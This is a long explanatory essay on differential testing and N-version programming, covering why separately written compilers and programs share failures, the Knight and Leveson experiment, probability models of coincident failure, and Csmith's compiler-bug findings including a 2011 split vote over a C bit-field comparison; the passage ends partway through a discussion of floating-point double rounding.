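# Bugs shared across implementations: what differential testing of compilers and protocols cannot see

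## What is differential testing, and how can agreement hide a bug?

Differential testing is a way to find bugs in software by giving the same input to several programs that do the same job and comparing their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is probably wrong. The programs are *implementations* of one *specification*, the document that defines what they must do. C compilers, for example, implement the C standard. Testers don't have to work out the right answers in advance, which saves them effort. Engineers have used the method on compilers, JavaScript engines and flight-control software.

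Running differential testing for longer does not always expose the bugs that implementations share. A bug shared by every implementation produces no difference in their outputs, while a bug shared by most of them produces a difference that makes the correct implementation look faulty. How much this matters depends on how often separate implementations go wrong in the same way, which is an empirical question about compilers, protocol software and, more recently, AI models built from common data and methods.

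### The oracle problem

Testing a program requires an input and a way to tell whether the output is correct, which testers call a *test oracle*. A short script can produce millions of inputs, but correct outputs to compare against are hard to get. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck for automated testing in general.

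A crash is never the right answer, as McKeeman (1998) points out in *Differential Testing for Software*. But a program that runs to the end and prints 4,117 may be right or wrong, and for a random input, somebody usually has to work through the same tedious steps as the computer to find out. Some programs exist only because nobody knows the answer. Barr and colleagues recount that the computer scientists Davis and Weyuker proposed a substitute for these cases, which they called a *pseudo-oracle*. Another team writes a second program for the same task, perhaps in another programming language, and the tester compares the two outputs.

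Engineers were already using the idea on safety systems in the 1980s. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, a report to NASA, reviews several cases. In one, two teams wrote separate versions of the protection software for a nuclear reactor, and the testers assumed that a result was correct whenever the versions agreed to within a numerical threshold. In another reactor project, engineers compared two versions after finishing every other check and found 18 more errors, about 14% of all those they detected. Knight called the method comparison testing, while McAllister, Tai and Vouk (1987), in *Experiments in Fault Tolerant Software Reliability*, called it back-to-back testing. The current name, and the practice of running the programs on enormous numbers of random inputs, go back to McKeeman's paper.

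### The procedure

McKeeman tested C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. A compiler translates source code into machine code, so each test input was a C program. He tested one compiler and used the others for comparison.

Differential testing starts with generating inputs. A compiler's first stage rejects most strings of random characters, so they never test the later stages. McKeeman's team therefore built generators at seven levels of quality, ranging from ones that produced random characters to ones that produced programs that compile, run and print the final values of their variables, so that differences between compilers appear in the output.

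Next, every compiler processes the same test, and an automatic analyser sorts the results. If the compiler under test crashes or never finishes, the analyser files the test as a crash or a hang. If all the test programs run to completion but print different outputs, it files the test as a difference. If everything runs normally and the outputs match, it discards the test. It would therefore discard a test on which every compiler made the same mistake, along with millions of harmless ones, and keep no record of it.

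With three or more implementations, a vote can suggest which one is at fault. In *JEST*, a study of JavaScript engines, Park, An and colleagues (2021) give the usual rule that the tester reports a possible bug in an implementation when its result differs from the majority's. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), who built the random program generator Csmith, describe such voting as a heuristic in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*.

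In the last step, investigation, software shrinks the test and a person then decides whether the short program exposes a real fault. McKeeman's tool tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement or changing a constant to 1, and kept each change that preserved the symptom. This typically cut a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations. Sometimes the short program exposes no fault, because the specification allows more than one output. The C standard, for example, imposes no requirement on certain operations, which it calls *undefined behaviour*, so two correct compilers may treat them differently. McKeeman's team filtered out many of these false alarms by rerunning each suspicious program with a check inside every arithmetic operation and dropping the test if a check failed.

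### What a comparison detects

Only the investigator consults the specification, and every earlier step just compares outputs with each other. Definitions from Barr and colleagues let us state the consequence precisely. Let G(a) mean that the behaviour a is truly right, and let D(a) mean that an oracle accepts it. The oracle is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), meaning everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), meaning it accepts everything that is right. With two implementations, the oracle is the comparison, which accepts a test exactly when the two outputs are equal.

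This oracle is complete where the specification permits only one output, since two correct programs must then agree. It is not sound, because two programs can also agree on a wrong output. Where the specification permits several outputs, the oracle is not complete either, since two correct programs can differ. McKeeman recommends the method for replacing an old compiler with a new one, where soundness does not matter because the new compiler must reproduce the old results whether or not they were correct. The method measures similarity, and treating similarity as evidence of correctness requires assuming that separate programs seldom make the same mistake.

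### Three date libraries

An invented example shows what happens when that assumption fails. In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year. Suppose three date libraries, A, B and C, each compute the day after 28 February 1900. The correct output is 1 March, but a library that treats 1900 as a leap year returns 29 February.

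| Libraries with the bug | A | B | C | Discrepancy? | Library that the vote singles out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 Feb | 1 Mar | 1 Mar | yes | A, rightly |
| A and B | 29 Feb | 29 Feb | 1 Mar | yes | C, wrongly |
| A, B and C | 29 Feb | 29 Feb | 29 Feb | no | none |

When only A has the bug, the method works as intended. The tester sees that A's output differs from the majority result and confirms the bug by checking the calendar rule.

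When A and B share the bug, their results still differ from C's, so the tester has an input to investigate. A tester who checks the calendar rule will find that C is right and catch both bugs, but one who reports every minority result as a bug will send a false report to C's maintainers. McKeeman suggested using majority votes to score competing compilers, and argued that quality improves in any case, since the losing authors can "either fix the bugs or prove the majority wrong." That seems too hopeful, because C's maintainers might instead change their correct library to match the other two, which would lower its quality and remove the discrepancy.

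When all three libraries share the bug, a tester could run every date from 1800 to 2199 through them and find no disagreement to investigate. Yang and colleagues call this an "inherent limitation" of differential testing without an oracle.

Including the specification in the comparison can expose a bug that all the implementations share, but a majority vote may still determine whether the bug is attributed to them or to the specification. Park and colleagues tried this for JavaScript. They extracted an executable form of the official language specification, used it to generate tests with expected answers, and ran the tests on four engines. A bug common to all four would make their outputs differ from the expected one. If a few engines fail a test, the method reports bugs in those engines, and if most fail, it reports a probable bug in the specification. This is often correct. In the 2020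 edition, for example, the rule for the == operator mistakenly discarded errors raised during a comparison and returned "false", while the engines raised the errors. But if most engines had misread a correct rule, the method would have reported a probable bug in the rule.

### Wrong together, but differently

A *coincident failure* is any input on which two or more implementations are wrong, whether or not their wrong outputs match. It can go unnoticed only if the outputs match. Suppose that library A returns 29 February 1900 and library B, because of an unrelated bug, returns 2 March. Both are wrong, but they disagree, so the tester investigates and can find both faults from a single test, even if no correct library is included. Knight separates identical failures from other coincident failures because a comparison cannot distinguish an identical failure from a success.

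How often coincident failures match depends partly on how many outputs are possible. The question "Is 1900 a leap year?" has only one wrong answer, so any two libraries that get it wrong will agree. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, worked out the effect for an idealised case in which programs are equally reliable and fail independently, and every wrong output is equally likely. If three such programs are each wrong on one input in ten, all three are wrong together on one input in a thousand. With a yes-or-no output, comparing the programs reveals none of those shared failures. With 101 possible outputs, there are 100 ways to be wrong, and the chance that the second and third programs both match the first is 1/100 × 1/100. All three then give the same wrong output on only one input in ten million.

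In the same model, the probability that an agreed answer is correct rises towards 1 as more programs agree only if each program is right with probability above 1/k, where k is the number of possible outputs. For yes-or-no outputs, this threshold is one half. Below the threshold, each additional program that agrees makes the answer less likely to be correct.

These figures overstate the benefit of long outputs, because real mistakes do not produce evenly distributed wrong answers. Every library that mistakes 1900 for a leap year returns the same wrong date, 29 February. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that a fault with one conspicuous symptom can make a large set of outputs behave like a small one. A long numerical output therefore helps expose different mistakes triggered by the same input, but does very little to expose the same mistake made twice. The tester's choices can also shrink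 the set of outputs. The reactor engineers accepted any two results within a threshold, and McKeeman printed only a few significant digits of floating-point numbers because he was not interested in rounding differences.

### Faults that overlap in part

Faults in two programs can partly overlap, giving the same wrong output on some inputs and different outputs on others. Knight reports that in one large experiment with separately written programs, partial overlap was much more common than complete overlap.

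The date libraries show how such faults can be found. Suppose A treats every fourth year as a leap year, so it is wrong on 28 February in 1800, 1900 and 2100, while B uses a table that wrongly lists only 1900 as a leap year. On 28 February 1900 the two agree, and the comparison finds neither bug. On the same day in 1800 or 2100 only A is wrong, so the comparison reveals A's bug. Once A's maintainers fix it, the two libraries disagree on 28 February 1900, which reveals B's. If the tester draws dates at random from the 146,097 days between 1800 and 2199, a perfect oracle would need 146,097 tests on average to find B's bug. The comparison would need about 219,000, because A's bug must be found and fixed first.

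The general result uses two quantities. Let p be the probability that a random input triggers a fault, and let r, the *overlap ratio*, be the share of those failures on which the other program gives the identical wrong output. A perfect oracle finds the fault after 1/p tests on average. Comparing two programs takes at most 1/((1 − r)p), a delay by a factor of 1/(1 − r). The bound describes the worst case, in which the fault in the other program never shows up on its own. (B's error has an overlap ratio of 1, and the comparison finds it only because A's fault also shows up in other years.) For a fault that strikes once in a million inputs, a tester who wants a 95% chance of finding it needs these numbers of tests:

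| Method | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | 3.0 million |
| Comparison, r = 0.5 | 6.0 million |
| Comparison, r = 0.98 | 150 million |

The model assumes that programmers repair each fault as soon as they see it and add no new ones. Even so, it explains why Knight, who first thought comparison would be dangerous for critical software, came to a milder view. Heavy overlap mostly adds computing time. The wait to detect a fault becomes infinite only when r reaches 1 and no fault on the other side ever shows up separately.

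### Finding bugs and masking them

Comparison is also useful after testing is over. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and all the versions run side by side in the finished system. Knight describes two arrangements. With two versions, the system uses their output if they agree and switches to a backup if they do not. With three or more, it uses the majority's output. The second arrangement masks a bug without fixing it, because the faulty version's output never leaves the system.

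The same outputs can have different consequences in testing and in voting. If A and B share the leap-year bug and C does not, a tester sees a discrepancy and has time to investigate it. A voting system in operation must answer without time for a person to investigate, so it returns the majority output, 29 February. If all three outputs differ, the tester again has a discrepancy to investigate, but the voting system has no majority to follow. Both methods work well only when the bug is in a single version, since the tester finds it and the vote masks it.

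Knight points out a problem with comparing a set of program versions to remove bugs and then voting among the same versions in service. Each round of comparison removes faults that cause disagreement but leaves those that cause only identical failures, which a vote cannot mask. An earlier analysis of such systems had assumed that two versions are less likely to fail identically than to disagree. That assumption is reasonable at the start of testing, but after exhaustive comparison the probability of disagreement would be zero, while the probability of identical failure might not be.

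## How often do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

Early designers of N-version systems assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, both fail on about one input in a million. Earlier experiments could not settle whether this holds, and in two of them the researchers counted an output as correct whenever the versions agreed. Knight and Leveson ran a large experiment to test the assumption directly and published it in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

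### The launch interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal version of the Launch Interceptor Program, a simplified anti-missile system that reads up to 100 radar echoes as points in a plane and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The decision depends on fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Each program had to output the decision and its intermediate results, 241 true-or-false values in all. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities exposed by an earlier experiment. They answered questions by email and told the students not to discuss the project.

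The students received 15 sample inputs with expected outputs. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. This screening was fairly coarse, since a program that fails on 1% of inputs still has a 13% chance of passing 200 tests.

They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th, the "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the gold program's. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would represent about twenty years of use.

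The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 702 inputs out of the million. One poor program accounted for just over half of all the failures. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs:

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some of these would have happened by chance. To find out how many, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the measured failure rates of the programs. If they fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a random input is

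P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀p₁/(1 − p₁) + P₀p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + P₀p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇).

What remains, P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability of a coincident failure. The measured rates give a P of about 0.000127. For n = 1,000,000 inputs, the *independence baseline*, meaning the number of coincident failures to expect if the programs fail independently, is therefore about 127. The observed number, K = 1,255, is ten times that. Knight and Leveson measured the gap in standard deviations:

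z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

They obtained z = 100.5. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The excess shared failures were concentrated in certain pairs. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. By chance, the two would have shared less than one failure on average. In 126 of the 162 pairs with one program from each university, the two programs never failed on the same input.

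For a tester, the counts in the table are less alarming than the value of z. When one program failed, another picked at random also failed about 2% of the time. If failures had been independent, this would have happened 0.05% of the time. Even so, comparing a program with a second one would have exposed about 98% of the first one's failures. At most eight of the 27 programs failed on any one input, so comparing all of them would have exposed every failure, and a majority vote would always have picked the correct output. Testers seldom have 27 implementations, and with two or three, the share of failures they can expose depends heavily on which implementations they have.

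### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Some of the faults confined to one program were ordinary slips. For example, one programmer wrote y[i] instead of y[j], which made the program fail on 1,297 inputs.

The shared faults were generally more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is harmless in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers to limited precision, so the two comparisons gave different results in borderline cases. The mistake made each of the four programs fail on between 71 and 206 inputs, but it made more than one fail together on only eight. A shared misconception therefore does not always make programs fail on the same inputs.

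The failures caused by another mistake overlapped much more. A program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Suppose the two wrong outputs always matched and a tester had only these two programs to compare. As with the date libraries, the tester would find the rarer fault only after someone had repaired the more common one, which shows up alone on 194 inputs in a million. By the model in the earlier report by Knight, finding the rarer fault would take about 32,000 random tests on average, compared with 27,000 with a perfect oracle.

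If two overlapping faults appear alone equally often, that report's delay factor falls from the worst case of 1/(1 − r) to (2 − r)/(2 − 2r), where r is the overlap ratio. When r is 0.98, the tester waits about 25 times as long as with a perfect oracle, instead of 50 times.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later studied the faults in full in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, and found two ways in which failures coincided. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors, because parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases the errors looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the programs, but the same unusual inputs triggered them. For instance, three points almost in a line might cause an error in a circle calculation in one program and in an angle calculation in another. A tester therefore cannot rule out coincident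 failures by checking that the programs contain different faults.

Brilliant and colleagues doubted that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do much to reduce shared failures, and the experiment gives some support for that. When asked which parts had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson identified in their first analysis affected programs from both universities, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

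Difficulty may not be the only reason programs share mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and ordinary testing might catch unique mistakes more easily than shared ones, so shared mistakes make up a growing proportion of what is left. If so, the proportion of shared bugs in a program would depend on how thoroughly people had already tested it.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming at UCLA, disputed the result, as did three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their criticisms in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

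The critics thought the programs came from a casual classroom process with inadequate testing, and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. The average program in one UCLA experiment failed on 27% of inputs, compared with 0.07% in theirs, although they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually difficult. They also said the students had tested their own programs before the 200-case screen, which was used only to decide which programs to admit to the experiment.

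The critics also cited a newer UCLA study of flight-control software, in which six teams had removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. This does not refute the experiment's result, because independence concerns failures, and different faults can make programs fail on the same inputs. The UCLA study slightly supports the idea that testing leaves shared faults behind, because further tests after acceptance found five faults, two of which were an identical pair. But these numbers are small, and code inspection then found six more faults, all different.

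Avizienis considered the launch interceptor problem too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was 6 pages long and the UCLA specification was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that theirs was short because it left out how to do the job. They seem right on this point. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ, and the UCLA researchers had themselves concluded that part of it was overspecified.

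Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised an objection that matters more for differential testing. Knight and Leveson had counted every coincident failure, but a voting system returns a wrong output only if the versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system left without a majority has also failed, which is true in operation but not in testing. They also reported that voting separately on each of the 241 values did not change their results. Each value is either true or false, so a vote among three programs gives a wrong result only if at least two get the same value wrong. This suggests that many of the coincident failures matched, at least in part.

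A second experiment did more to settle the argument. NASA and four universities produced 20 programs from one specification, using a development method close to the one the critics recommended. A group that included John Kelly, another of the critics, ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. The size of the effect in other kinds of software is still uncertain. Students wrote the launch interceptor programs, which were only a few hundred lines long, and Yang and colleagues never saw a majority of C compilers give the same wrong output.

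### Why separate work does not produce independent failures

A year before the launch interceptor paper, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown why one should expect such a result even if the programmers never communicate. Imagine all the programs that competent programmers might write for a specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on x. An easy input has a θ near 0, and an input that catches out one programmer in ten has a θ of 0.1. The average of θ over the inputs that occur in use is p, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input:

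p = E[θ]

Now choose two programs separately. On any *particular* input x, their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)². On a random input, the probability that both fail is the average of this:

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ is defined as Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

If θ is the probability that a separately developed program fails on a given input, and p is the average of θ over all inputs, then two programs that failed independently would both fail on the same input with probability p². The actual probability is p² plus the variance of θ, which is positive unless θ is the same for practically every input. Two programs therefore fail independently only if all inputs are equally difficult, which is true of hardly any real problem. When one program fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so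 the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

The effect can be large. If p = 0.001 and all the failures come from 1% of the inputs, on which θ = 0.1, then E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. The two programs fail together on 1 input in 10,000, compared with 1 in 1,000,000 if their failures were independent.

In the launch interceptor data, a random pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs per million, while the independence prediction, averaged over all pairs, was 0.36 per million. If these figures are used as rough estimates of E[θ²] and p², the variance of θ accounts for about 97% of the joint failures.

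### Voting can pay without independence

In the same model, a system that takes a majority vote of three versions fails on input x when at least two of them do, which has probability 3θ² − 2θ³. In the example with θ = 0.1 on the hard inputs, this probability is 0.028, so the system fails on 2.8 inputs in 10,000 overall, compared with 10 for a single version. If the versions' failures were independent across all inputs, the system would fail on only 0.03 inputs in 10,000. Voting makes failure less likely on inputs where θ is below one half, but more likely where θ is above it, so a majority of three fails 65% of the time on an input that 60% of programs get wrong.

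In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs and again found dependent failures. They credit Les Hatton with the argument that multi-version systems can bring useful gains in practice without independence. The experiments of the 1980s support his argument. Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for systems of three. In the NASA experiment, the rate fell from 0.006 to 0.0002. Voting cut failures by a factor of between 15 and 30, although independence would have brought Knight and Leveson's rate down to about 0.000001.

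Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, that several versions can be expected to improve on one, but that there is no agreement about how much. That uncertainty hardly matters for a word processor, but aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of flight-control software to occur less than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates. An engineer who multiplies two modest failure rates to get one in a billion is assuming that the versions fail independently, an assumption that failed in the launch interceptor experiment.

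### Choosing different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all come from the same population, so the same inputs tend to be hard for all of them. A project manager could instead require the teams to use different programming languages, design methods or testing techniques. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and the probability that one program of each kind fails becomes

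P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. In the running example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard for each method. If the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, the programs never fail together. If half of the hard inputs are the same, they fail together on 1 input in 20,000, which is half the rate for two programs written by one method but still 50 times the rate for independent programs.

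On average, pairing an A program with a B program is never worse than choosing at random between a pair of A programs and a pair of B programs, because (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, so 2E[θ_Aθ_B] is at most E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]. A mixed pair can still be worse than two programs written by the better method if the other method is bad enough.

In practice, it is hard to know which differences between methods change which inputs are hard to handle correctly. Using a new language may prevent a forgotten assignment, but it won't help a programmer who doesn't realize that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. A manager can use the mathematics to work out how much could be gained from methods with different weak spots, but not to find such methods.

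### The limit set by a common cause

In the example with θ = 0.1, adding more versions keeps reducing the probability that all of them fail, because nine programmers in ten handle even the hard inputs correctly. Adding versions doesn't help on inputs where a shared cause, such as an error in the specification or in a library they all call, makes every version fail, because θ = 1 on those inputs.

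Suppose that 5% of each version's failures come from such a *common cause* and that the rest are independent. The probability that all n versions fail together is then approximately

0.05p + (0.95p)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks rapidly as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. However many versions there are, the rate of joint failure never drops below 0.05p. For p = 0.001 the limit is 1 input in 20,000, and two versions already come close to it:

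| Versions | All fail, if independent | All fail, if θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs | All fail, if 5% of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 19,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20,000 |

The last column is the most troublesome for differential testing, because a common cause is likely to produce the same wrong output in every implementation. Adding a sixth implementation with the same flaw does not help.

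The launch interceptor programs show no sign of a common cause on this scale. If 5% of the average program's failures had come from a cause shared by all 27, there would have been about 35 inputs on which every program failed, and there were none. However, the experiment could not have detected a mistake that the gold program shared, although Knight and Leveson thought such a mistake very unlikely. A cause also does not have to affect all 27 programs to hide failures from a tester who has only two. For example, program 20 failed on every input on which program 8 failed.

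## Do C compilers share miscompilations?

The launch interceptor programs were short student exercises. C compilers are a better test of whether mature implementations share bugs, because they are far larger and professional teams correct them for decades. Their most damaging bug is the *miscompilation*, in which a compiler silently produces machine code that does not do what the source program specifies. Yang and colleagues searched for compiler bugs for three years with their random program generator, Csmith, and never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

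That is good evidence about the kinds of program Csmith generated. For other kinds, engineers have documented cases in which separate compilers gave the same wrong answer.

### How Csmith makes a test fair

A disagreement between two compilers proves that one of them has a bug only if the test program has a single correct output, which is hard to guarantee in C. The 1999 edition of the standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. It also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options, such as which function argument to evaluate first. A Csmith program must never have undefined behaviour, and its output must not depend on any unspecified choice.

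Csmith writes a program by choosing statements and expressions at random and checking each one before keeping it. For example, if calling `func` may change `p`, the value of `p + func()` depends on whether the compiler reads `p` before or after the call, so Csmith discards the call and picks something else. Other problems depend on values known only at run time, so Csmith adds checks to the program itself, such as small functions that examine two numbers before doing arithmetic on them.

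When each test program finishes, it prints a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its global variables. The testers compile the same program with different compilers and compare the checksums. About a tenth of the programs apparently never finish, so the testers set a time limit.

Comparing the outputs of two compilers is valid only if both make certain choices the same way. For example, the C standard lets each compiler choose the width of an integer, as long as it documents the choice. Yang and colleagues thought realistic programs could not avoid depending on such choices, so a program generated by Csmith may correctly print different checksums on 32-bit and 64-bit machines.

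By 2011 the group had reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, whose own C compiler is Clang. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. A version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux compiled a simple comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255.

### What the finding covers

Yang and colleagues had never seen a majority of compilers give the same wrong output, or a vote among compilers end without a clear winner. They had "not seen even two unrelated compilers produce the same incorrect output" for a Csmith program, and they contrasted this with Knight and Leveson's experiment. A reader of John Regehr's blog post *Who Fuzzes the Fuzzer?* asked whether he ever found the same bugs in several compilers, and Regehr, a member of the group, answered "almost never."

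The group argued that most compiler bugs are in the stages that work on the *intermediate representation*, a simplified internal form of the program, and that each compiler has its own representation. The front end translates source code into this form, the middle end rewrites it to make the program faster, and the back end turns it into machine code. Of the 79 bugs the group reported in GCC, 49 were in the middle end. In LLVM, 75 were in the middle end and 74 in the back end.

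One of the LLVM bugs shows why such mistakes tend to be unique to one compiler. LLVM simplified the condition "x equals 0 or x is less than −3" to "x is less than −3", which gives the wrong result when x is 0. Dropping the first half is safe only if its constant is smaller than the one in the second half. LLVM did check this, but it compared the constants as unsigned numbers, and −3 as a 32-bit unsigned number is 4,294,967,293. Another team might write the same optimisation but would have no particular reason to make the same mistake. Faulty safety checks like this one were the most common root cause of the miscompilations the group examined.

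The diversity of intermediate representations is a hypothesis that the group did not test. The finding is also narrower than the contrast with Knight and Leveson suggests, because they counted every coincident failure, whereas Yang and colleagues described only wrong outputs that matched. Coincident failures almost certainly did occur. In one experiment, the group ran a million random programs through many versions of GCC and LLVM. The worst version of LLVM miscompiled about 7.5% of them and the worst version of GCC about 0.04%. Even if those two versions failed independently, both would have miscompiled about 32 of the same programs. But the 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so two unrelated mistakes would hardly ever produce the same one. The finding is therefore evidence that compilers seldom make the same mistake, but it doesn't show much about whether they fail on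 the same inputs.

The findings also depend on what Csmith put into its programs. The group checked suspicious programs by hand, so they would have noticed when most of the compilers were wrong, but not when all of them made the same mistake. They designed Csmith to test the middle end. Every Csmith program passes the front end's syntax and type checks, and the group left out variations that the front end would remove, such as extra brackets. They acknowledged that Csmith was "rather poor at finding gaps in standards conformance." For example, it did not test functions that take a variable number of arguments. In 2011 its programs also contained no floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

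Csmith tested front ends least, which probably favours the conclusion that compilers do not share bugs. Each team designs its own middle end, but every front end has to implement the same standard. If two teams misread a sentence of the standard in the same way, the resulting bug is more likely to appear in the front end.

### The split vote of July 2011

The group saw its first vote without a clear majority about a month after its paper appeared. On 11 July 2011, Xuejun Yang extended Csmith to generate the comma operator. The next day, Regehr posted a program on which six tools split three to three.

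The program compares a variable `x`, which holds −3, with the expression `(0, s.f1)`. The comma operator evaluates and discards the value on its left, then returns the value on its right, here `s.f1`. `s.f1` is a *bit-field*, an integer stored in a fixed number of bits that the programmer chooses. It has one bit, so it can hold 0 or 1, and here it holds 0. The comparison `x >= (0, s.f1)` therefore seems to test whether −3 is at least 0. The program prints 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false.

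GCC, KCC (a research tool) and CompCert (a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness for much of its code) printed 0. Clang and the compilers from Microsoft and Intel printed 1.

C's conversion rules could produce an answer of 1. When a C program compares a signed integer with an unsigned one of the same width, the compiler must first convert the signed number to unsigned. This turns −3 into 4,294,967,293, which is at least 0. The programmer declared the bit-field as unsigned, so the result depends on whether it is still unsigned when the comparison happens.

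Under the standard's *promotion* rule, a compiler converts small integers to the signed type `int` before comparing them, if an `int` can hold every value of the original type. For a bit-field, those are the values that fit in the field's width, here 0 and 1. An `int` can hold both, so the field becomes signed, −3 stays negative and the answer is 0. Regehr made this argument in his original post, and Ellison (2011) made it independently in *split vote!*, a message to a mailing list about the formal meaning of C.

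Readers then found a gap in Regehr's post. The promotion rule's exception covers bit-fields, but it is unclear whether `(0, s.f1)` is still a bit-field. The result of a comma operator has the type of its right operand. One passage of the standard suggests that the field's type is plain `unsigned int`, in which case the result is an ordinary 32-bit unsigned number, the exception does not apply, and the answer is 1. Another passage describes a bit-field as an integer type with the specified number of bits, which favours 0. An official clarification confirmed that promotion depends on the field's width, but did not cover whether the comma operator's result keeps that width. Regehr added a note the next day conceding that the program was subtler than he had thought.

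Removing the comma removes the ambiguity. Ellison found that Intel's compiler then printed 0, but one of Regehr's readers reported that Microsoft's still printed 1. Microsoft's compiler thus appears to have ignored the rule about width altogether, while Intel's was wrong, if at all, only when the comma was present. In the same thread, Jones (2011) guessed that few programmers use the comma operator, so Intel's developers had probably not dealt with this combination.

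These compilers could print the same wrong answer for different reasons because a comparison has only one wrong result. Csmith's long checksum does not help detect such errors, because two compilers that get only the comparison wrong will compute the rest of the program from the same wrong value and print the same checksum.

The vote did not help decide which answer was right. *The problem with differential testing* (Cuoq, 2013) points out that Frama-C, a C analysis tool that Cuoq helps develop, also gives 0, so adding it would have produced a 4–3 majority for 0. Regehr's readers tried two compilers from IAR, and both printed 1, so adding either of those instead of Frama-C would have produced a 4–3 majority for 1.

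If the standard requires 0, three unrelated compilers gave the same wrong output, and the paper's finding held for about a month. If the standard permits both answers, Clang and Intel's compiler have no bug here and the program was not a fair test. The standard seems ambiguous enough to leave the question open. Either way, the disagreement appeared even with optimisations turned off, which suggests it came from the front end. That fits the group's hypothesis, since differences between intermediate representations cannot prevent two front ends from implementing the same interpretation of the standard.

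### Two compilers with one back end

Cuoq's post is mainly about a worse outcome, in which every compiler he tried produced the same wrong result. It concerns floating-point numbers, which Csmith did not generate.

An ordinary floating-point number, or *double*, has 53 significant bits. Some processors also offer an extended format with 64. Multiplying two doubles directly rounds the exact product once, to 53 bits. Multiplying them in the extended format and then converting the result back to a double rounds it twice, which occasionally gives a different answer. In decimal, for example, 1.46 rounds to 1, but rounding it first to 1.5 and then to a whole number gives 2.

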